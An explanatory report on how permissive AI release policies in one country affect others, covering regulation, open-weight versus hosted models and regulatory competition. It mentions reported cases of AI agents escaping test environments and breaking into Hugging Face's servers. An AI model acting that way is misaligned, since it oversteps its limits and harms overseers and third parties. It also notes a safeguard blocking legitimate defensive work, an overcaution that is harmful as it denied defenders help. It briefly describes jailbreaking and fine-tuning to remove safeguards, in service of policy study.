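# Cross-border effects of permissive AI release policies

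## What a permissive release policy is and how its effects cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them, and people almost everywhere use them. The terms a government sets for releasing these models therefore also affect people in other countries, who did not elect that government.

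Release means making a model available to people outside the company that developed it. A permissive release policy is a rule, or the absence of one, that lets developers release models without binding safety conditions or prior approval. The releasing jurisdiction is the country whose rules allowed the release, and the receiving jurisdiction is the country where someone uses the model or is harmed by its use. Supporters of permissive policies point to faster research, cheaper tools and access for countries that could not build their own frontier model. Critics point to cyberattacks, fraud and help with weapons, any of which can harm people in countries that had no part in the decision.

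### Hosted and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A developer can release a model without releasing its weights by hosting it. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and a user in another country sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source": *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases that developers describe as open leave out the training data or the full code.

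The choice of release policy affects which safeguards a developer can enforce. A developer can clean the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its outputs and watch accounts for abuse. Refusal training changes the weights, so it is included in any downloaded copy. Filters and abuse detection run alongside the model, on a machine that a hosted provider controls. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter. They can also get past the refusals by jailbreaking (wording requests so that the safeguards fail) or fine-tuning (training the model further on new data). Özcan and colleagues describe both as cheap and easy. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

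Users jailbreak hosted models too, but the provider can then tighten the filter, close the account or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall published weights. A government that changes its mind about a hosted model can order the provider to act, but there is very little it can order once copies of an open-weight model are on servers abroad.

### Five ways to be permissive or strict

A government makes at least five separate choices about AI releases, so countries do not fall on a single scale from permissive to strict. It decides whether developers need approval before release, what safety work they must do, which uses the law forbids, who is liable for damage, and whether developers may publish a model's weights.

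China comes closest to requiring prior approval. Every public-facing generative AI service there must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who argue for firmer regulation in the United States in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that developers had filed more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. That figure doesn't show how closely anyone examined the models. Özcan and colleagues found that the Chinese measures of 2023 focus more on content control, intellectual property and user rights than on testing for unexpected abilities, so a model could pass such a review and still be good at breaking into computers.

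The US federal government does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary review. A developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on classified tests of cyber capability. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) says the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short. Outsiders could not easily check these points, because the White House finalised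 the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

By May 2026, however, all five major American laboratories had voluntarily agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before public release, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported. Washington can also restrict a particular model without a licensing system. In June 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to deny two models to foreign nationals.

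The European Union does not approve general-purpose models in advance either, but it sets binding safety conditions for them. Under its AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must notify the European Commission during development, assess risks, test the models against deliberate attack and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

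These powers have been in use for only a few months. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Late in the year, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI after their AI agents broke out of test environments. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only requests for information. It is not yet clear whether the Union would take a leading model off its market.

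In the United States, safety conditions come mainly from state laws. California's frontier-safety law has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in 2027, but a presidential order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of the bill's two authors was still reworking it at the start of December. In the meantime, a voluntary White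 House accord commits six companies to internal controls and an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI act. Özcan and colleagues expected a bill in 2025, but the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed none. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models but depends on developers' cooperation.

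Rules about use apply whatever the release policy. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a supplier's system falls under the ban if it is intended to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification and the safeguards do not reliably prevent it. The wording about modification seems to leave it arguable whether the ban covers an open-weight model that produces such material only after someone else has fine-tuned it.

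Developers can also forbid uses through their licences, but this is a weak control once the weights are published. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

None of the four jurisdictions has a general ban on publishing weights. The EU lightens some duties for models under a free and open-source licence, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that open models with systemic risk carry the additional safety obligations. A developer loses the open-source treatment if its licence limits the model to non-commercial or research use, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*.

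In China, official support for open models coexists with the filing requirement. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" and also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a tension that Beijing has not resolved. He also observes that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights if it wanted to, so each major release reflects a judgement that the risk was acceptable.

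The table shows the position as of the start of December 2026, except for the United Kingdom's lack of a frontier AI bill, which is as of September. The entries on liability and most of those on permitted uses are based on Graylin and Rosenwasser, who wrote in July.

| | United States | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | None at federal level; voluntary access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None for general-purpose models; developers must notify the Commission of systemic-risk models | Security assessment and filing before a public service opens | None under a frontier AI act; evaluation by agreement |
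| Safety conditions | No federal frontier statute; California's law in force, New York's from 2027 | Risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reports for systemic-risk models; enforceable since August 2026 | Binding, with the weight on content and user rights | No frontier AI act |
| Permitted uses | Criminal law against AI-assisted hacking and fraud; state rules for companion chatbots | Bans on manipulative systems and, since December 2026, on systems that make non-consensual sexual images | Political censorship, protection of minors, compulsory labelling of AI content | Online Safety Act duties on self-harm content |
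| Liability | No federal AI liability statute; lawsuits under existing law | Strict product liability extends to AI; member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026 | Provider answers for outputs and training data; regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist | Ordinary law, with no frontier AI act to add to it |
| Publication of weights | No federal permit needed | Allowed; lighter duties for open-source models without systemic risk | Allowed and officially encouraged, though the state could stop it | Allowed; no specific framework |

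Each jurisdiction in the table is permissive in some respects and strict in others. China has the strictest pre-release checks for services but actively encourages open-weight release, which no one can reverse. The United States has no federal pre-release check, but developers still face a state safety law and possible lawsuits. The United Kingdom leaves frontier developers largely alone but regulates harmful content online.

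The effects on people abroad also depend on whom each rule protects. China's filing duty applies to services for the public in China, so it gives little protection to a company in Brazil that downloads Chinese weights and runs them itself. EU duties, by contrast, cover non-EU providers who supply AI systems to Europe or whose outputs organisations in the EU use, as 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This scope is meant to limit regulatory arbitrage, which is placing an activity under a laxer jurisdiction's rules while still serving people in a stricter one. People abroad may therefore get no protection from a country's strict rules, and its lax rules may affect them less if their own jurisdiction has rules.

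### Measuring the effect on other countries

Suppose investigators find 100 harmful uses in one country involving a model released in another. Suppose also that in 80 of these cases, the same person would have done the same thing with another tool if a stricter rule had prevented the model's release. The releasing country's policy then accounts for the other 20 cases, not all 100.

That difference is the spillover, the harm in a receiving jurisdiction under a permissive policy elsewhere minus the harm there under a stricter one, other things equal. Here, S = H(permissive) − H(strict) = 100 − 80 = 20. The 80 cases are an example of displacement, the movement of users or developers to another model or jurisdiction when one is restricted.

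Investigators can sometimes count the incidents in which a model played a part, but they can only estimate what would have happened without it. That estimate depends on several factors that people tend to conflate in public debate.

The alternative rule has to be specific. Keeping a model off the market, allowing it only as a hosted service and delaying it for a month of tests are all stricter than unconditional release, but each would prevent a different share of the 100 uses. A rule also prevents nothing if developers would have done what it requires anyway. If every American laboratory already submits its models for testing and acts on the results, a law requiring the tests would change little until one of them stopped. A release can therefore do great damage abroad even if the permissive policy causes almost none of it.

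Substitutes may also be less effective than the released model. The count of 20 measures the added harm only if the 80 displaced uses would do equal damage with either tool. If the other tool would have done only three-quarters as much damage, the released model is also responsible for a quarter of the harm from those 80 uses, or 20 units. The spillover is then 40 units of harm, although there are still only 20 additional incidents. This figure falls as substitutes improve, so an estimate made when a model is released may be wrong a year later.

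The spillover can also benefit other countries. A hospital abroad might use the released model to find and repair weaknesses in its systems before an attacker exploits them. In that case, a stricter policy would have left the hospital worse off.

Benefits other than avoided harm fall outside the definition and must be counted separately. The evidence for them is thin. Özcan and colleagues cite a report by GitHub, a platform for software developers, that counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before. The report also described a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which it linked indirectly to open AI tools. These figures show that people abroad use such tools, but not how much of that activity would have happened with hosted or older models. Claims of benefit need this comparison as much as claims of harm do.

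### Three separate questions

To tell whether one country's permissive release policy causes spillover, meaning more harm in other countries, researchers have to compare its effects with those of a stricter rule.

Permission may also change what others regard as acceptable, which is a separate effect from spillover. Legitimation occurs when a government or company gains a justification that others accept, or oppose less, because someone else has already permitted the same conduct. Normalisation occurs when a practice comes to seem ordinary because it is common or visible, without anybody having justified it. Either could happen without any spillover in the short run. If all 100 users in the example would have found another tool, the release would have added no harm, but a second government could still cite it when defending a release of its own. Evidence of these effects would come more from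 how officials argue and what the public tolerates than from counts of incidents.

Some argue that permission is justified where developers are responsible. This requires developers to be trustworthy, meaning competent and reliably motivated to do what they are trusted to do, which is distinct from whether others trust them. Developers have made different choices under permissive rules. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, the web edition of the report by Özcan and colleagues, compares two cases from 2025. Anthropic judged that its hosted model Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that, without a common rule, the amount of testing before a release and whether the weights are published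 depend on the company. It cannot establish that R1 was the more dangerous model, because those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk.

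## How capability released in one country reaches users in another

A model released in one country can harm people in another only if someone can use it against them. The routes by which open-weight and hosted models reach foreign users differ mainly in who can cut off access later.

### From published weights to use abroad

On 16 June 2026 Z.ai, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. By July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and was running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers did not use Z.ai's hosted service, so the company could not monitor what they asked the model to do. A criminal group could also download the weights and run the model where Z.ai cannot monitor it.

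The developer has the most control before publication. In August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners and then published the weights under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and resell them with almost no conditions. During the two weeks, Z.ai could still have cancelled the release, or the Chinese government could have stopped it.

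Copying an openly released model takes only storage and an internet connection. If Hugging Face deleted the original files, earlier downloads would still work, and people who had them could upload them elsewhere. Many users fine-tune the model, for instance on documents in their own language, and they can also remove its safeguards.

Running a large model is the most demanding step. CAISI used H200, B200 and B300 chips, which Nvidia makes for data centres and few individuals own. But people can rent such chips, and some cloud companies host open-weight models and sell access. These companies can monitor their customers, but a customer banned by one company can use the same model through another or run it on a rented server.

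Price is a minor barrier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro. The same run cost roughly $85 with either of two older hosted models from Anthropic.

### Hosted access and its withdrawal

The provider of a hosted model can control foreign use by refusing customers at sign-up. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The provider can also monitor what customers do. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development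 of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Finally, the provider can withdraw the model. After the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company suspended access to one of them, Claude Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the restriction, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A week later, the Trump administration was still debating how to release the Anthropic models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Washington could still loosen or tighten access to Fable 5, an option Beijing lost for GLM-5.2 once Z.ai had released it.

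Withdrawing access to a model prevents only future use. Customers keep any code or instructions the model has already given them, and a provider may take months to notice a careful abuser.

A hosted model's abilities can also spread through distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. Graphistry, a company that tested the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If GLM-5.2 was distilled from those models, abilities that the American companies offered only through hosted services ended up in weights that anyone can download.

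Hosting a model is reversible only in the sense that someone can end access to it. AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible", but the same permanence can benefit users abroad. A hospital that builds its software on downloaded weights doesn't have to worry that a foreign government will order the provider to cut off its access.

### The unilateralist's curse

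When nobody can undo a release, it matters how many governments can permit one. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if they think it would. The action therefore happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it, even if all the others have correctly judged it harmful. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

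This can happen even when everyone means well. Suppose developers in each of *n* jurisdictions want to publish the weights of a model with the same dangerous ability, and publication would do more harm than good. Each government mistakenly permits it with probability *p*, independently of the others. One government gets the decision right with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one mistaken permission is therefore

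1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If five jurisdictions each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. To reduce that chance to 10%, each government would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because governments read the same research and sometimes test models together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If all five governments always made the same mistakes, the combined risk would be 10%, the same as for one government. If they reached a common judgement half the time and decided independently otherwise, it would be about 25%.

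Governments' decisions could also diverge. For example, one might refuse permission because a release elsewhere had already given its citizens the model. If no two governments made the mistake at once, the combined risk would be 50%. With these error rates, the combined risk must be between 10% and 50%, however the decisions are related.

Governments are unlikely to err equally often. If one jurisdiction makes the mistake 40% of the time and each of the other four makes it 2% of the time, the chance that at least one makes it is 45% if they decide independently. Nearly all of that risk comes from the lax jurisdiction.

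The relevant *n* may also be well below five, because it counts only jurisdictions with a developer that could build such a model. For the most capable models, that may be just the United States and China. If each has a 10% error rate, the combined risk is 19%. Permission to release a model also has no effect until a developer uses it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that companies that publish weights have not always done so for their most advanced models.

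If four countries each have a 10% chance of wrongly permitting the release of a capability and decide independently, there is a 34% chance that at least one will permit it. A strict rule in a fifth country therefore keeps the capability out of published weights in about two cases out of three. The benefit is smaller if users can turn to other models that are nearly as good.

Having many decision-makers helps when a release would be beneficial. If five governments each wrongly refused such a release 30% of the time, independently of one another, all five would refuse it in only about 0.2% of cases. But if any one of them could veto a release worldwide, an error rate of 10% each would block 41% of beneficial releases. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that members of a group consider the others' judgement before acting alone, which does not require a universal veto.

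The formula fits published weights better than hosted services because publishing weights once makes the model available everywhere, and no other government can reverse that. A mistaken permission for a hosted model may last only until someone notices it, and other governments can restrict the service in their own territory. If authorities caught and reversed half of the mistaken permissions before anyone came to harm, the effective error rate would fall from 10% to 5%, and the combined risk for five jurisdictions would fall from 41% to 23%.

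### The US gun ban and homicides in Mexico

The formula gives the chance of a mistaken release but not how much harm follows abroad. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013) measured such harm for guns in *Cross-Border Spillover*, which studies Mexico after the US Federal Assault Weapons Ban expired in September 2004.

Congress passed the federal assault weapons ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit, so its end in 2004 was not caused by anything happening in Mexico. California kept its own ban, which dated from 1989. Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had no state ban, so shops there could again sell military-style rifles to the public. After 2004, rifle production more than doubled in those three states but did not change in California.

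The researchers compared Mexican municipalities near crossings into the three states with municipalities near crossings into California, before and after the ban expired. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally along the whole border. They also controlled for drug seizures, incomes, migration and other possible causes of violence. They ended the study in 2006 because Mexico's government began a military campaign against the drug cartels that December.

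Homicides rose by 60% more in municipalities at the non-California crossings than in municipalities 100 miles away. The researchers estimated that the end of the ban led to 238 additional deaths a year within 100 miles of the border, or 21% of all homicides there in 2005 and 2006. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because the reported standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 12% to 128% for the 60% estimate. A simpler comparison of only the 38 municipalities on the border gave 181 additional deaths a year, but only three of those municipalities were next to California.

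Other results make it more likely that rifles were the cause. The Mexican military seized more rifles near the three states, but handgun seizures did not clearly rise. Homicides without guns did not follow the same pattern. The increase in killings began within a quarter of the ban's expiry.

The effect depended heavily on local politics in Mexico. During seven decades of rule by the Institutional Revolutionary Party, many local officials took bribes to leave drug cartels alone, which kept violence down. Competitive elections made these deals harder to sustain, because neither side knew who would be in office next, and rival cartels began to fight over territory. Dube and colleagues measured competition by the effective number of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares, so two equally strong parties give a value of 2. Their model predicts 118 additional homicides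 a year with average competition in every municipality in the area, and 444 with competition one standard deviation higher everywhere.

The start of the ban in 1994 had no detectable effect on homicides in Mexico. Dube and colleagues attribute this partly to the weaker electoral competition of the time, but acknowledge other explanations. Guns last for years, so stopping new supplies does little at first to reduce the number in circulation. They warn that, for the same reason, restoring the ban might not quickly reduce the violence.

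Mexico had strict gun laws, yet the end of the US assault weapons ban in 2004 still seems to have led to more deaths there. A country's own rules may likewise not be enough to protect it from AI released elsewhere. Cartels could also have bought weapons from other countries before 2004, and some guns did enter through Central America, so the existence of other suppliers doesn't prove that a permissive rule is harmless. How much damage an AI release does abroad probably also depends on local conditions, such as how well hospitals and banks maintain their computer systems. A ban imposed after a model's weights are published would leave existing copies in place, just as a ban on gun sales leaves guns already sold in circulation.

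The size of the effect found for guns can't be applied to AI models, and the method can't easily be repeated. Smugglers took guns across the border one to three at a time, at a cost that rose with distance, so researchers could compare nearby places with more distant ones. Model weights reach every country with an internet connection at almost the same moment, so no place offers the comparison that California did. Hosted models may offer better comparisons, because providers open and close access country by country. A released model can also help defenders, so it could increase or reduce harm overall.

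### Llama and the Chinese military researchers

Evidence about AI can show three different things: that people abroad can obtain a capable model, that someone has used it for a harmful purpose, or that that use caused harm that would not otherwise have happened.

An early case concerns Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on military material to make ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it could not take the weights back. A few days later it opened Llama to US defence agencies.

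The ChatBIT case shows how people abroad can copy and modify a published model against its developer's wishes. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and the Llama model they started from was already dated. Chinese companies had also published their own models by then, so the team might have built something similar without Llama.

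### GLM-5.2 and its safeguards

GLM-5.2 is much more capable than the early Llama. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the dual-use biology tasks, which involve knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it.

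CAISI's results were more mixed. It gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working attacks from known software flaws. Its refusals seem to have depended more on the stated purpose than on the work itself. In biology, it answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the published version with its safeguards intact, so people using a modified copy could get more help than these results suggest.

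On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. CAISI tested the American models without the filters applied in public use. An ordinary customer would therefore get less help from GPT-5.5 than its score suggests, while anyone running GLM-5.2 can use all of its ability. The gap in what an attacker can do may be narrower than the gap in the scores.

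### The lag between hosted and open models

AISI estimated how long cyber abilities remain available only through hosted services. It matched each open-weight model with the hosted models that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. The comparison used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts allowed at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier.

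AISI also used simulated company networks. The one it describes in detail has about 20 connected machines, and an attack on it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had few such networks, and none had defenders trying to stop the attack.

Together, the tests put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The cyber result is not unusual, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had cited outside data putting the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

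These figures don't cover the newest abilities of hosted models, because researchers can measure a lag only once an open-weight model has caught up. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes tested later, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. An open-weight model can be only a few months behind an older hosted model and still be far behind the best one available.

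AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the most capable hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A country benefits from this only if its defenders can use those models. The US order of June 2026 barred foreigners from two of them. Such a restriction is meant to keep dangerous abilities from people abroad, but it can also leave foreign defenders less time to prepare.

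### Evidence of use and harm

The tests show what people can do with open-weight models, but most of the documented criminal use involves hosted ones. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, makes this point while arguing that the risks from open weights need urgent attention. One of its examples is a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT, a hosted American service, for investment and romance scams until OpenAI disrupted it in July 2026. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also concedes that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved hosted models.

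This pattern may partly reflect who can observe misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records and publish what they find, but nobody has comparable records for a model running on a private server. Criminals may also prefer hosted models because they are more capable and easier to use. The published cases are not enough to separate these explanations, so a low count of cases involving open-weight models is weak evidence that criminals rarely use them.

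Open-weight models have also been used for defense. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate. According to CBS News, safeguards on Anthropic's hosted models had blocked Hugging Face's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack because they misclassified the work as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face's experience supports their argument, although a hosted provider could also have met the need by giving vetted investigators a less restricted account.

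These cases don't show how much harm a stricter release policy would have prevented. For open-weight models, investigators may have to get the evidence for an estimate from seized computers or server rental companies. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to these models before criminals use them routinely.

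## Whether permissive rules push other governments to loosen theirs

One country's permissive release policy could harm people abroad even if nobody in their country used the released models. If their own government loosens its rules to keep up, they lose protection against AI from every source, including domestic companies. That harm is a spillover from the first country's policy only if their government would have kept its rules strict had the first country done so.

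### Races to the bottom and to the top

Governments compete through regulation when they set rules partly to attract or keep businesses. A company that finds one country's rules costly can move the activity to another country, which is called regulatory arbitrage. The first government may then relax its rules to win the company back. If other governments respond in the same way, the result is a race to the bottom. In 1890, for example, New Jersey passed a liberal incorporation law with low fees, and Delaware copied it to attract companies.

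A race to the bottom happens only when complying with a rule costs companies more than moving would and they can still reach their customers from the new location. The government must also care more about losing the companies than about the harm the rule prevents.

These conditions seem to coincide less often than people once feared. The legal scholar Anu Bradford notes in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that businesses have not moved in large numbers to countries with weak pollution rules, although there are some examples. Competition may also be hard to see in written law. The economists Davies and Vadlamannati found that developing countries competed more through weak enforcement of their labour laws than through the laws themselves.

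Strict rules can spread too. California has a large market and a preference for strict environmental and consumer standards. A manufacturer that wants to sell there has to meet those standards, and may find it cheaper to make all its products that way than to run two production lines. This is the California effect. Bradford calls the global version the Brussels effect, and gives the conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules can govern business worldwide:

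- The jurisdiction has a large domestic market, so companies lose a lot by leaving it.
- Its regulators have the capacity to write and enforce complex rules.
- It is willing to set strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move, such as sales to consumers, and not to something that can, such as capital.
- Companies cannot legally, technically or affordably keep a different standard for other markets.

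Bradford uses the term "de facto effect" for companies following EU rules worldwide although no other government requires them to. The effect becomes de jure when other governments adopt the rules. Exporters may encourage their own governments to do this because, having paid to comply, they want their competitors at home to pay as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the money already spent on compliance becomes a barrier to new competitors.

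A product that meets a strict standard is usually legal under a permissive one, so companies can apply the strict standard abroad without any government changing its law. Permissive rules cannot spread this way. They affect people in a strict country only if companies get around its rules or its government relaxes them.

Frontier AI meets Bradford's conditions only in part. A developer would have to maintain two models to offer some countries a version without refusal training. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call this kind of split "early forking" and expect its cost to encourage companies to sell one compliant product everywhere. A hosted provider, however, can turn on filters in just one country. Safety measures built in during training therefore seem more likely to spread than filters.

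While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that companies would apply parts of it outside Europe and that other governments would copy parts of it. They also thought developers of general-purpose models might make their models meet some EU requirements by default, so that customers could use them in regulated products.

### The regulatory game

*AI regulation*, a 2025 article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes regulation as a three-step game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate a technology, usually only within its own territory, where enforcement is cheapest. Companies then comply, leave the market or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still supplying customers in the regulated country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or responds, for example by enforcing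 the rule more strictly or extending it to conduct abroad.

Within one country, the game between the government and companies can end with no rule, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving. Evasion is easier for digital services than for bulky goods, because blocking a foreign website is harder than seizing cars at a port.

Google Books shows how a company can do legally risky work in one jurisdiction and still serve users in another. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it successfully relied on fair use, a defence in American copyright law. EU copyright law did not apply to the scanning because it happened outside the EU, but people in Europe could still use the service and see short extracts.

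AI developers may be able to do something similar with training. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. But a developer would have to stay out of the European market altogether to escape the Act's safety duties. Apple and Meta have both held back new AI models from Europe, citing its unpredictable regulation.

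When several governments set their own rules, companies can also influence the rules of the country they move to. The jobs and exports they bring give that country's government a reason to keep regulation light, while people elsewhere bear some of the harm. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives.

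The international game has four possible outcomes, which depend on how far governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere.

| Outcome | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments accept some arbitrage | Consumer protection law |
| International harmonisation | Differing rules are costly, and governments can agree on common ones | Cooperation on competition law |
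| One jurisdiction's rules prevail (the Brussels effect) | Companies want one product worldwide, and other governments do not insist on a laxer one | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C on iPhones |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules despite the cost | Online content rules, which led Google and Meta to leave some countries |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional cooperation between friendly countries, because governments increasingly treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. They doubt that a Brussels effect will emerge. They expect less EU influence than Siegmann and Anderljung do, but both forecasts could be partly right, because companies might use EU safety practices worldwide while other governments refuse to copy EU law.

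Two countries can have incompatible rules that are both strict, so fragmentation does not have to mean weak rules. But Lancieri and colleagues warn that companies could play governments off against each other until the rules are too weak to work. They see early signs of this in campaigns against AI safety laws and privacy protection in AI.

### A two-country example

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between a strict and a permissive release policy. The invented numbers below show how well each country does, with A's result first. Most of the argument depends only on which numbers are larger, not on their exact values.

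| | B is strict | B is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is permissive** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

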